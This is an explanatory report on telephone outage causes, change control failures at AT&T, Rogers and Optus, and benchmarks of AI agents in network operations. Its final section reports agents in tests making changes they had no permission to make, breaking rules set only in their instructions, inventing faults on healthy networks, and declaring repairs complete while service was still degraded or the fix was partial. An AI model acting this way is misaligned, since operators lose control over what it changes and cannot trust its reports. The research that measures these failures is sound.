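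GAO asked companies about smaller outages than the FCC's rule covered, including those that affected as few as 10,000 customers or lasted as little as 15 minutes, and it checked only some of their answers. Ten of the reported outages, 1 percent of the total, accounted for 54 percent of the customers affected.

*Lessons from the PSTN for Dependable Computing*, a later study by Enriquez, Brown and Patterson, used the reports for 2000 to compare three measures. (PSTN stands for public switched telephone network.) The study added blocked calls, which are calls that failed because of the outage. It did so because counting customer-minutes overstates how many people an outage at three in the morning affects.

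| Cause, 2000 | Share of outages | Share of customer-minutes | Share of blocked calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 38% | 33% | 40% |
| People outside the company | 16% | 30% | 24% |
| Hardware | 30% | 19% | 25% |
| Software | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Overloads | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Software's share was modest by every measure, which supports Kuhn. But overloads had fallen from 44 percent of customer-minutes to 1 percent, and Enriquez and colleagues don't discuss why. They also removed 24 of their 203 reports. Most of these lacked information, but they removed four because the numbers were inconsistent with the rest and might have been wrong. That was reasonable if the numbers were wrong, but if they were correct, the study left out the kind of outage that can dominate a total.

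ENISA's figures vary even more. The 2020 figures come from ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2020* (2021), the 2021 figures from its summary for that year, and the rest from Naydenov and colleagues.

| Year | User-hours lost (millions) | Due to system failures | Due to human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 841 | 50% | 41% |
| 2021 | 5,106 | 7% | 90% |
| 2023 | 3,906 | 88% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,743 | 31% | 23% |

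A few very large incidents most likely explain the yearly swings in lost hours, rather than European engineers becoming less careful in 2021 and more careful by 2023. The share of incidents due to human error changed much less, from 26 percent in 2020 to 21 percent in 2023 and 19 percent in 2024. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that the fall in lost hours from 2023 to 2024 may reflect better networks and better outage management. But one year's fall is weak evidence of a trend when the total can rise sixfold from one year to the next. They also advise caution because countries have changed their reporting thresholds.

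### Rerouting and repair

Kuhn explained the network's reliability with two ideas from *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book by the sociologist Charles Perrow about disasters in complicated technical systems. The first is whether interactions between components are linear or complex. When they are linear, a component affects only those that come after it in the process. When they are complex, it affects many others in different parts of the system, and a fault's effects are hard to predict. The second idea is coupling, which describes how much slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, steps must happen at fixed times and in a fixed order, while a loosely coupled one leaves room to wait, change the order or go another way. Perrow thought accidents were most likely in systems with complex interactions and tight coupling.

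Kuhn classed the telephone network as loosely coupled. If one route fails, a switch tries another, and a caller who cannot get through can try again in ten minutes. An aircraft whose flight controls depend on a computer, by contrast, is tightly coupled, because a failure of a few seconds may destroy it. The telephone network's loose coupling makes its interactions more complex, since switches must keep exchanging information about their traffic and condition to choose good routes. Kuhn thought this trade-off was a good one for a network whose purpose is to connect two points by any available path.

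Loose coupling also gives people time to act. Operators could usually change a switch's software while it ran, and manufacturers could correct it from thousands of miles away. According to Kuhn, people fixed many failures in under an hour, and restarting the switch was a sufficient temporary fix in a significant number of software outages.

The outage durations partly support this. Software outages were the shortest, averaging two hours, and Kuhn's data include only outages long enough to be reported, so a fault that operators fixed in 20 minutes would not appear. But software may simply be quicker to repair, because an engineer can reload a program remotely, while someone has to drive to a broken cable and dig it up. The reports don't show how long the same software faults would have lasted without rerouting or without operators, so nobody can separate these explanations.

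Rerouting can take a long-distance call around a failed switch in the middle of its path, but it cannot help people whose own lines end at that switch.

The same network can be loosely coupled for one fault and tightly coupled for another. Kuhn called the 1990 collapse the network's most spectacular failure from complex interactions, but it also involved tight coupling between the programs that controlled the network, even though the voice network itself was loosely coupled. Two messages within a hundredth of a second were enough to reset a processor, and alternative routes then brought more traffic to the switches that were still working.

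Mobile networks are probably more tightly coupled than the one Kuhn studied, because every phone depends on the core. AT&T Mobility's network disconnected some 125 million devices in 2024, which led to about 14,000 million lost customer-minutes in the nearly two hours before the rollback alone. That is more than 80 percent of Kuhn's total for all causes over two years. The comparison is rough, since the network is larger and most of its users were asleep, but the failure of a local exchange could not have caused an outage on that scale.

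### When "human error" is only a label

Company staff caused a quarter of the outages in Kuhn's data and 38 percent of outages in 2000. Enriquez and colleagues concluded that human error was the most significant cause of outages, and their research group set out to build computer systems that tolerate it. Others might conclude that companies should remove people from the work. Both conclusions depend on how the people who filled in the outage reports defined a cause.

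The form that GAO sent to telephone companies shows why it is difficult to classify outages by cause. Lightning damage counted as an act of God, unless it resulted from improper grounding, in which case it was a procedural error. A defective patch from a manufacturer was a software problem, but a mistake in installing a good patch was a staff error. These rules are sensible, but they make the classification depend on how far back the investigator looks. Improper grounding may result from a bad manual, which may in turn result from a company's failure to test it.

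FCC reports distinguished between the direct cause, which set off the outage, and the root cause, which made it possible. Enriquez and colleagues give the example of a hidden software error that a technician triggers by a mistake during maintenance. This outage would be classified as a human error by its direct cause but as a software failure by its root cause. European regulators face the same choice with faulty software changes. In 2024 they put 341 million user-hours from such changes under human errors and 183 million under system failures. Had they put them all under system failures, human errors would have accounted for about 61 million user-hours instead of 402 million.

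One way to test the label "human error" is to ask whether another competent person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. If so, replacing or retraining the person will not help much, and the company needs to change the task. A misconfiguration and a skipped review led to AT&T Mobility's outage in 2024. Both were human errors, but that is no reason to prefer better training over a system that refuses unreviewed changes.

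The counts also leave out outages that people prevented, such as when a technician noticed an odd reading in time. When people shorten an outage, the reports show only a shorter outage, not the work that shortened it. So a 38 percent share of outages does not mean that automation would prevent 38 percent of them. Automation would remove some mistakes, add others made by its designers, and perhaps remove some of the repairs people make.

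### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the work, but they make mistakes too, and they leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with the hardest tasks and gets less practice for them.

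Bainbridge gave several reasons why such an operator will struggle. People cannot watch a screen attentively for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Without practice, operators lose both their manual skills and the detailed knowledge that comes from running a system. When the automation does fail, the operator first has to find out what state the system is in, often in a hurry. The most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may therefore require the most spending on training.

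Whether automating routine repairs reduces total outage time depends on how much slower staff become at difficult ones. Suppose a network has 1,000 faults a year. Software corrects 950 of them in seconds. Staff fix 40 routine faults in an hour each and 10 difficult ones in ten hours each, which makes 140 hours of outage. If the company automates the 40 routine repairs and the staff remain as good as before, the total falls to 100 hours. But if the staff lose the practice those repairs gave them and each difficult fault takes 15 hours, the total rises to 150. At 14 hours per difficult fault, the total stays at 140. The average time per staff repair would be a misleading measure, because it rises from 2.8 hours to at least ten even if automation reduces the total.

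Some telephone outages fit Bainbridge's account, such as Telstra's in July 2026, when staff could not interpret the timing alarms. But a company can also lose expertise by cutting staff or buying unfamiliar equipment, without automating anything. Experts also make mistakes in a hurry, as T-Mobile's engineers did in 2020.

Researchers cannot tell from the outage reports how much automation contributes, because the published figures give only causes, customers and minutes. They would also need to know how often the staff had practised each repair by hand. Bainbridge suggested that operators regularly take manual control where that is safe and practise on simulators where it is not, although nobody can program a simulator with an unforeseen fault.

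## Change control in telephone networks and why it fails

Kuhn's and ENISA's figures both suggest that customers lose more service to software changes than to mistakes already in the software. Carriers still have to make changes to add capacity, correct defects and replace old equipment. They rely on change control to catch a bad change early, or at least to undo it quickly.

In November 2024, nine months after AT&T Mobility's nationwide outage, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) listed six recommended practices that could have helped prevent or limit the outage. They came from the Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council (CSRIC), a committee of industry and public-safety representatives that advises the FCC, and all six had been available to carriers for almost a decade or longer.

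### One change from start to finish

Suppose a mobile carrier has 20 gateways, computers that pass calls between its customers and the rest of the network, and wants to install new software on them. A careful carrier goes through eight steps:

1. It rates the risk. The rating determines who has to approve the change and how much testing it gets, so a good rating keeps a dangerous change from passing as routine.
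2. An engineer writes a method of procedure or picks an existing one. It tells the staff to divert calls to another gateway, lock the first one so that it takes no new calls, install the software, unlock the gateway and bring the calls back. Written instructions guard against leaving out a step or doing the steps in the wrong order.
3. Colleagues review the procedure. They should catch mistakes that its author has overlooked.
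4. The carrier tries the change in a laboratory that imitates the live network and its traffic. This should reveal defects in the software and conflicts with other equipment.
5. Staff make the change in a maintenance window, usually in the small hours. The timing does not prevent a failure, but fewer people are making calls, and there is time to undo the change before morning.
6. They change one or two gateways and wait before they touch the rest. This staged rollout should confine any fault that the laboratory missed to a small part of the network.
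7. They check the service itself by making calls through the changed gateway, including emergency calls. A gateway can appear healthy on a screen while calls through it fail.
8. If something is wrong, they roll the change back, following a plan they wrote beforehand.

The FCC's list covers most of this. It recommends that carriers update their procedures periodically, include a plan for backing out, test in a laboratory, check complex changes before and after making them, and see that contractors follow the current procedure. The notice also attributes recent outages to missing peer reviews and management approvals. But none of the six practices covers rating risk or staged rollout, and the wording leaves carriers a good deal of freedom. For example, they only "should consider" laboratory tests.

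The risk rating deserves more attention because it determines which other checks a change must pass. Suppose peer review, senior approval, a laboratory test and a check of the service each catch 80 percent of bad changes, independently of one another. Only 0.2⁴, or one bad change in 625, gets past all four. If a mistakenly low rating lets staff skip the senior approval and the laboratory test, 0.2², or one in 25, gets through, which is 25 times as many.

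### What a trial on five switches could have shown

AT&T's faulty software of December 1989 is a good test of how much a staged rollout can do. It ran on 114 switches for about a month before the collapse, which is

114 × 31 ≈ 3,500 switch-days.

One collapse in that time suggests a rate of one per 3,500 switch-days. If AT&T had first tried the software on five switches for two weeks, the trial would have lasted 70 switch-days. The chance of seeing the fault would have been about

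70 / 3,500 = 2 percent.

Even this figure is probably too high. The fault appeared when a switch returned to service and sent calls to neighbours with the same new software. In the earlier model of the cascade, each switch had 20 such neighbours, and at busy times each neighbour had a 10 percent chance of failing. A trial switch would have had at most four such neighbours, so the chance that its return brought down at least one would have been 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴) instead of 88 percent.

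However, a single event is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If the true rate was five times higher, the trial had about a 10 percent chance of exposing the fault. At the estimated rate, AT&T would have had to run five switches for nearly six years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

A trial without trouble would therefore have been weak evidence that the software was safe. With 95 percent confidence, 70 trouble-free switch-days rule out only faults that occur more often than once every 23 switch-days. Across 114 switches, a fault at that rate would occur about five times a day.

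Such a trial would mainly have limited the damage if the fault appeared. With four neighbours and the same 10 percent chance, each failure causes 0.4 more on average, so one reset leads to 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 failures in all. The other 109 switches would still have had the old program. AT&T would have lost a switch or two for a few seconds, and its engineers would have known which program to suspect.

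btw.media recommends this kind of limited trial, with warning signs agreed beforehand that would stop the rollout. Going slowly afterwards would have helped too. If AT&T had started with 5 switches and doubled the number every two weeks, it would have built up 1,050 switch-days before it went beyond 40 switches, enough for a 26 percent chance of seeing the fault. It could have done better still by restarting the trial switches on purpose in live traffic.

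### AT&T in New York, 17 September 1991

Some controls fail because nobody carries them out. AT&T's switching centre in Lower Manhattan routinely changed over to its own generators on days when warm weather put a heavy load on the public electricity supply. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reports that when staff did this at 10 am on 17 September 1991, a faulty rectifier, a device that converts alternating current into direct current, kept the generators from taking over. The centre fell back on a battery with a reserve of about six hours.

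The operators did not notice the alarms or the messages on their console. They learned of the problem at 4:30 pm, when they tried to return to the public supply, and the battery ran out before they could fix it. AT&T's long-distance service to and from New York failed for seven hours, which cut off the city's air traffic controllers. More than a million customers lost the service, according to Time.

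If somebody had checked after the changeover which source was powering the switches, the staff would have had nearly six hours to act. AT&T wrote to the FCC that no system had an inherent flaw and that the trouble arose because "existing procedures were not followed". But according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*, the same letter promised mainly technical remedies. AT&T would test the alarms at its most critical offices and at every site with the same power arrangement, and finish replacing its older power plants, for which it had set aside $150 million that year. Those plans seem inconsistent with the idea that only the employees had failed. In *Network Security and Reliability*, Noll (1992) blamed management's procedures and policies for this and two other big AT&T failures in 1991.

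### Rogers, 8 July 2022

Rogers had a more elaborate system of change control, with an algorithm that rated the risk of each change. In July 2022 the company was in the sixth of seven phases of upgrading the core network that carried both its mobile and its fixed-line services. At 4:43 am, staff who were tidying up the settings of the distribution routers, which connect customers' traffic to the core, deleted a filter that limited the routing information these routers passed on. The resulting flood of routing information reached every core router in the country within 15 minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service.

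Xona Partners' report for the CRTC explains why nobody had tested the change. Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk. Later phases were rated medium, and the risk-rating algorithm rated the sixth low because the earlier ones had gone well. A low rating meant the change needed no laboratory test, approval from higher up or extra scrutiny. Xona Partners considered the low rating contrary to industry norms, under which a change to such a filter is always high risk.

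Past success is some evidence of safety when a company repeats the same change. It is much weaker evidence when the change is different, and the earlier phases had not removed this filter. Even five successes with identical changes prove little, because if one in ten such changes fails, all five will still succeed 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

A staged rollout works best when a change affects only the machines that receive it. Routers pass information to one another, so making this change on a few of them first might not have contained its effects. A laboratory test or a limit on the core routers would have protected the network better.

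The outage also cut off the remote access Rogers's staff needed to roll back the change. They controlled their equipment through a separate management network, but it ran over the core that had just failed. The network operations centre had no backup link from another company. Many employees could not telephone each other because they were also Rogers customers. About five hours into the outage, the company began sending SIM cards from rival carriers to its remote sites.

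Without the error logs from the failed routers, the engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had made several changes that night, and the engineers did not know which one to undo. They concentrated on the core routers, where the symptoms were, but the fault was in the distribution routers. Some routers can automatically return to their old settings unless an engineer confirms the new ones within a set time, which helps when a change cuts off the engineer's access to the router. Rogers had not turned this feature on, although Xona Partners were unsure whether it would have helped with the distribution routers.

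Rogers did take one precaution that worked in July 2022. It had learned from an outage in April 2021 to readmit phones gradually, so it limited registrations until the network was stable. This prevented the kind of overload that prolonged AT&T Mobility's outage in 2024.

Rogers has since built a separate management network, put limits on its core routers and written a new risk algorithm, which would have rated the change that caused the outage as high risk. Xona Partners approved of the algorithm but noted that it was complex and that its effectiveness would become clear only with use. According to the CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter to the company, Rogers confirmed that it had carried out all the recommended measures.

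### Optus, 18 September 2025

Optus had paid Nokia, the Finnish equipment maker, to run much of its network. In September 2025 Nokia was upgrading 18 of Optus's firewalls, which filter traffic between parts of a network. Fifteen upgrades had gone well. During preparations for the sixteenth, at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia, most emergency calls stopped working in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. They did not work properly again for almost 14 hours.

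Optus's board commissioned a review from Kerry Schott and published it in December 2025. The trade publication CommsDay covered it in three articles that TelSoc reprinted. Hochstein quotes and criticises the review in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*.

The Regency Park firewall sat in front of a session border gateway, which handles voice calls. According to Information Age's *Human error caused deadly outage*, when an upgrade affects such a gateway, staff normally divert its calls, lock it, upgrade the firewall, unlock the gateway and bring the calls back. But this type of firewall did not require these gateway steps. In six earlier upgrades of the same type, the most recent on 4 September, nobody had locked a gateway.

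This time, an Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution". Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight on 18 September, but nobody had diverted the calls, so they kept arriving at a gateway that no longer accepted them. The outage began and ended before the firewall upgrade, which was due the following night. Schott found no explanation for splitting the work over two nights. If the work had been done in a single window, the gateway would have been locked for about six hours.

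Ordinary calls failed only briefly, because phones registered again through other gateways. Each emergency call needed a new registration, and the phone had to select another gateway, another carrier or an older type of network. Optus's network timed out inactive emergency calls after 10 seconds, while other Australian carriers waited 150 to 600 seconds. Optus had cut the time from 600 seconds because certain Google phones could not reach Triple Zero again after a failed call, and a shorter wait was supposed to help them retry sooner. Schott's review suggests that the change made phones less likely to reach another network during the outage.

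Phones also behaved differently. In laboratory tests, Apple phones that received a quick refusal usually tried a second address and often got through. Those that received no answer searched for a 3G network, although Australia's carriers had shut theirs down. Some then found another carrier after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Schott told a Senate inquiry in February 2026 that the emergency call system had not kept pace with the move to 4G and 5G, according to TelSoc (2026).

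### The ten mistakes

Schott's review counts at least ten mistakes at the two companies. In order, they are:

1. Some engineers did not attend the project meetings that assessed the effect of the work.
2. The plan did not clearly tell anyone to divert traffic before isolating the firewall.
3. Nokia chose the wrong method of procedure, one from 2022 that left out the diversion.
4. Three Nokia engineers reviewed the procedure and did not notice the missing step.
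5. Nokia classified the change as having "no impact" and, without good reason, as urgent.
6. The inventory of equipment listed the firewall as low risk.
7. Nokia carried out the work according to the wrong procedure.
8. Alerts went off at both companies. Nokia took its own for a side effect of the work. Optus asked Nokia whether there was a connection, and neither company investigated further.
9. The engineers who checked the change afterwards did not notice that more calls were failing.
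10. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failure of a region.

This list includes almost every step of change control. The two ratings let the work skip a deeper engineering review and the senior board that examines risky changes. Staff had used a newer, correct procedure at the same exchange a few weeks earlier.

The three reviewers probably all overlooked the missing step because their reviews shared a weakness. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of noticing the omission, all three would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But they all read the same document, and a reviewer who checks whether a procedure is correct may never ask whether it is the right procedure for the job. As with Telstra's clocks, several checks that rely on the same source may be little better than one.

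### Thirteen hours of warnings

The first alert came within minutes of the change and the second about half an hour later. Two days after the outage, Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said the network's measurements had shown nothing abnormal after the change. He added that Optus did not specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. The review later found that the checks had shown a rise in failed calls.

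From 10:13 am, five customers correctly reported to Optus that they could not reach Triple Zero. The operators, following a script that asked about immediate danger, passed on none of the reports. At 1:31 pm the South Australian ambulance service alerted Optus, which finally tested emergency calls. Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 pm, and service returned within minutes.

The rollback was therefore quick and easy, and nearly all of the delay came from not knowing that anything was wrong. Test calls would have been the simplest way to find out. About three quarters of emergency calls were failing, so if each test call from the affected area had an independent one-in-four chance of connecting, the chance of three all connecting was less than 2 percent. The testers would have needed different kinds of phone, since one model may connect every time while others fail.

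The review counted 605 attempts to call Triple Zero, of which 150 connected: 84 by another path within Optus and 66 through the other two mobile networks, Telstra and TPG. One of the articles that TelSoc reprinted says instead that all 605 failed. Optus told the Senate the same, according to iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*, but it counted 605 telephone numbers and noted that some of the calls may have come from automatic systems, such as public defibrillator boxes. The iTnews article appeared before the review, so the review's breakdown is probably more accurate.

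The number of deaths linked to the outage has also changed. Reports first gave four, then at least three, and Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* gave two when the review came out. It is hard to establish that someone would have survived if a call had gone through.

### Discipline and its critics

Schott concluded that the mistakes "can only be explained by a lack of care" and a lack of discipline in following procedure. Optus's board accepted all the recommendations. Its chairman, John Arthur, said the company would impose financial penalties on the staff it held accountable and dismiss them "in appropriate cases", according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*.

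There is a case for this, since the company had failed to connect thousands of emergency calls only two years earlier. If people can skip planning meetings or leave alerts unchecked without consequence, others will probably do the same, and the controls will no longer be followed.

Hochstein objects that the review blames engineers without finding out why their decisions made sense to them at the time. For example, the review calls Nokia's reasons for choosing the 2022 procedure "unclear" and does not explain why the plan departed from the six earlier upgrades. Without those answers, Optus cannot know whether the next engineer will do the same. Hochstein also points out that the seventh mistake was correctly carrying out a procedure that three people had approved. Two of the most harmful decisions, isolating the firewall and shortening the emergency timer, were meant to make the network safer.

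Hochstein goes too far in claiming that none of the ten mistakes was a failure to follow the process. Missing a meeting was such a failure, and using an outdated procedure probably was too. In the review, Schott also looked beyond individuals and criticised Optus's weak risk and audit functions, its distant relationship with Nokia, and a crisis manual of more than 40 pages that nobody would read in a crisis. Hochstein praises the parts on Nokia and crisis management.

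But Hochstein has the better argument on the central point. Three reviewers missed the same step, which suggests that another competent engineer could easily have missed it too. If Optus replaced all three, someone else could still choose the 2022 procedure. Optus could instead withdraw old procedures when new ones replace them, or have the gateway reject a lock while calls are still arriving, and either measure would work even if staff were careless.

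Punishment may also make staff less willing to speak up. Several people had doubts before this change, and none raised them with anyone more senior. Schott noted that morale seemed poor at Nokia's offshore operation and that this might discourage staff from challenging errors. The threat of dismissal could make staff more reluctant, unless Optus limits it to people who knowingly ignored a rule.

Penalties against the company avoid some of this difficulty. In July 2026 Australia's communications regulator took Optus Mobile to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of its duty to connect emergency calls. According to ACMA (2026), the maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total. Optus and related companies paid just over A$12 million after the 2023 outage. A fine near the maximum would give the board a reason to fix the system, whoever made the mistakes.

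Optus has already restored the 600-second timer and brought forward its plan to take network operations back from Nokia. It has also expanded automated test calls and set up a team to watch emergency calls constantly, according to The Nightly's *Singtel flags Optus minority stake sale as telco faces pressure*.

Alerts during planned work remain a harder problem. Schott found it "astounding" that staff could overlook them because work was under way, since the work itself might have gone wrong. Hochstein replies that such signals are often ambiguous. After the Rogers outage, Xona Partners advised carriers to suppress unnecessary alarms during every type of change, so that staff could concentrate on the important ones. This advice is sensible if engineers know in advance which alarms are harmless. The engineers at Regency Park thought they knew, and a system built on their judgement might have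 hidden the alerts altogether.

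## What AI agents do in network operations and how reliable they are

When Optus lost emergency calls in September 2025, staff misread alarms, reviewed the wrong procedure and did not test the result. An AI agent could now attempt to interpret alarms, review procedures and test results. The harm it could do by making a mistake depends largely on what its tools let it change.

### Four levels of authority

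Suppose an AI agent had been on duty at Telstra on 8 July 2026, when the timing alarms began to arrive at 4:20 am. Its authority could have been any of these:

| Authority | What the agent could have done | What a mistake could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Read and diagnose | Query the time servers and report that Melbourne was sending out the year 2006 | Engineers look in the wrong place |
| Propose a change | Draft the commands to isolate the Melbourne server | An engineer runs a bad command |
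| Make a change after approval | Run the commands once an engineer agreed | The agent does more than the engineer approved |
| Make a change alone | Isolate the server at once | A bad command reaches the network before anyone sees it |

Telstra's staff isolated the server at 7:11 am. An agent that isolated it without human help at 4:25 am would have saved more than two and a half hours. But if it had relied on the majority of the clocks, it might have isolated the servers that still had the correct time.

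A company can set an agent's authority separately for each command. It might let the agent restart a test server without approval but require approval before the agent changes a firewall.

### The telecom industry's scale

TM Forum, an association of telephone companies and their suppliers, grades networks from Level 0, which is fully manual, to Level 5, which is fully autonomous. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* lists five tasks that the scale covers: noticing what is happening, analyzing why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal, or intent. At Level 4 the system handles the first four and shares the fifth with people. At Level 3, according to an undated paper by the equipment maker Nokia, machines help people decide but still rely on human oversight.

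An agent that changes a network without human approval therefore belongs at Level 4, and one that waits for approval belongs at Level 3 or below. This match is approximate, because TM Forum grades a whole process in one part of a network, and the system that runs the process does not have to be an AI agent. Outsiders cannot learn from a Level 4 certificate which commands an agent may give.

Operators have been slower to reach Level 4 than some had hoped. *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs* (Serberis, 2024) reported that by November 2024, fourteen had announced that they aimed to reach it in some of their operations by 2025. Four months later, *Autonomous networks* (van der Lande, 2025), from the same consultancy, said that early attempts had had limited success.

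A TM Forum report of March 2026 was more optimistic. It described more and more operators declaring and validating Level 4 in specific parts of their networks, and TM Forum had presented 37 certifications for progress towards that level in November 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. In IBM's undated survey *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6 percent of operators put themselves at Level 4, and 22 percent expected to be there within three years. Nokia places most operators between Levels 2 and 3.

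These figures come from companies that sell automation or want to be seen using it. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* points out that TM Forum's evaluation tool is a self-assessment. TM Forum's *Scaling to AN Level 4 to unlock network value* describes operators as gradually moving beyond early uses, with challenges still ahead.

### Agents in operators' networks

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Telstra trial in which agents detect an unplanned infrastructure outage and resolve it by moving important network applications to healthy hardware. The agents act without waiting for a person, which is the highest of the four levels of authority. Moving applications helps when a machine breaks, but it would not have helped in July 2026, because the machines in Telstra's core were working but had the wrong date.

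Suppliers and researchers mostly emphasise faster diagnosis. *From Automated to Autonomous* (2026), which proposes a network design built around agents, gives the example of a fault in the part of a 5G core that registers phones. An agent analysed the fault in 3 minutes, compared with 15 for a fixed script and 30 for a person. Total repair time fell from 36 minutes to 5, almost entirely because the analysis was faster.

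An agent can save some of that time even if it isn't allowed to change anything. *ARGUS* (Senja, 2026) describes an assistant that reads metrics, logs and the state of the machines, then posts a diagnosis in the chat channel that the engineers on duty already use. It correctly identified the cause of all ten faults that Senja injected, but the test was small and included no cases without a fault.

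### Finding the fault

Researchers at the equipment maker Huawei built a harder test, *CTBench*, from real maintenance cases (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen senior engineers prepared its 234 tasks. In 126 of them the agent had to find the cause of a fault, and in the other 108 it had to work out the path traffic takes through the network. The agents typed commands and received recorded output from real equipment, so they could not damage anything.

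The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.5, reconstructed 88.0 percent of the paths but found the complete cause of only 47.6 percent of the faults. Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 reconstructed 32.4 percent of the paths and found the complete cause of 34.9 percent of the faults. An agent got credit for a fault only if it named the right device, the right part of it and the right cause, and missed none if there were several.

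Codex also ran only about half of the diagnostic commands the engineers considered necessary. Yan and colleagues conclude that agents often reach correct answers without the evidence an operator would want. The scoring may partly explain this finding, because it accepts one set of commands per task and gives no credit for other ways of establishing the same fact.

Agents also have to recognise when nothing is wrong. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on trouble tickets about small emulated networks, in which real networking software runs in separate containers on one computer. Two agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the third used GPT-5; both models are older than the best current ones. Another model graded their answers. When a fault existed and the ticket described it accurately, the agents averaged 0.93 out of 1. They did about as well when the ticket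 blamed the wrong device, because their own checks contradicted the ticket.

On healthy networks they did worse. The table shows how often each agent reported a fault that did not exist, as a share of the runs in which it gave an answer:

| Wording of the ticket | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, with a suspected cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| Apologetic, no suspected cause | 32% | 20% | 39% |
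| Unsure, no names or addresses | 34% | 74% | 45% |

The agents had usually disproved the complaint, but then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity to present as the cause. SADE, which has extra diagnostic playbooks, did this most often on the technical tickets, perhaps because the playbooks gave it more to find. On the vaguest tickets, Claude Code also ran out of turns without answering in 49 percent of its runs.

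The harm from such errors depends on what the agents are allowed to do. Suppose an operator receives 500 technical tickets about a healthy network. At the average false-alarm rate of 17 percent, the agents would report 85 faults that do not exist. Engineers would waste time investigating these reports if the agents can only read network data, but the network may receive 85 unnecessary repairs if the agents can make changes on their own.

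### Changing a network

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 480 configuration tasks in emulated networks of several devices. An agent could read settings, change them, run checks and wait for the network to settle. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved, so any configuration that worked could pass. Agents with the best models solved many of the tasks. Those with weaker models often failed because they departed from the specification, planned badly or gave up after an unexpected response, rather than because they lacked knowledge of the commands.

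How an agent issues changes can matter as much as which model it uses. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti et al., 2026) gave the same model the same job through different interfaces. The model failed all six times with a raw command line. It succeeded all six times, at roughly a tenth of the cost, with an interface where it requested a service and ordinary software worked out the commands, checked the result and rolled back failures. Software that engineers wrote beforehand and could test now handled much of what the agent had to work out for itself on the command line.

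None of the agents in this pilot damaged another customer's service, even through the raw command line. Bracciale and colleagues credit the network, which kept customers separate, and not the agents' care. The number of runs was also too small to show that damage is rare. If the true chance of damage is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance of six clean runs falls to 5 percent only when the damage rate *p* is 39 percent, so six clean runs cannot rule out a rate of, say, one in three. For large *n*, the 95 percent upper limit on *p* after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*. An operator who wants 95 percent confidence that an agent causes damage in fewer than one change in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs.

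Written instructions are a weak way to limit what an agent does. In *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner*, Pandey and Küpper (2026) connected a language model to a working 5G core in a laboratory. The model read the core's load and proposed which functions should run separately during a surge. Rules limited which functions it could pick for each purpose. When those rules appeared only in the instructions, two models broke them in 13 of 44 plans. In a later trial under the live system's normal conditions, the rate was one in 20.

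Pandey and Küpper then enforced the rules with software that removed forbidden choices and substituted a fixed plan if the model's output was unusable. All 33 usable plans from the live runs obeyed the rules without correction, though the software would have blocked any violation.

A permitted plan can still be a bad one. Pandey and Küpper judged that the models chose correctly in only five or six of ten new situations. A fixed two-clause rule, which they derived from the model's earlier choices, was correct in seven. They suggest that the model may be more useful for working out such a rule than for running the network. Their system never reconfigured the core, so the experiment does not show how a bad plan would have affected callers.

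### Repairing a live fault

The most demanding recent tests give an agent a running system with a fault in it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 such tasks on three business applications: a chat system, an online shop and a package for accounts and stock. Like a modern mobile core, these applications consist of many cooperating programs, though they are not telephone networks. To pass, an agent had to bring the service back to normal within an hour, under continuing traffic. The repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of the original trigger, and the agent had to leave data and unrelated settings unchanged.

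Ten models made 3,000 attempts in total and passed about 35 percent of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 64.3 percent, at one of its higher reasoning settings. Averaged over all its settings, it passed 59 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 54 percent.

In 448 attempts, or 15 percent, the agent changed something it had no permission to change. Most of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault. The repair did not last in 782 attempts, and in 756 the agent reported success while the service was still outside its normal range. An attempt could fail in more than one of these ways.

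The agents often found the remedy but still failed. They typically took their first correct action after 3.3 minutes, and in 55 percent of attempts they carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59 percent of those attempts passed. In about half of the failures among these, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example with a queue of old requests still waiting. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety rule, often by adjusting a setting it had already corrected. Across eight models, the highest reasoning setting raised the pass rate only from 39 to 44 percent and more than doubled the cost.

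Incident-Arena also found that, on tasks with several faults, agents applied only part of the remedy in 595 attempts and declared 549 of those attempts complete.

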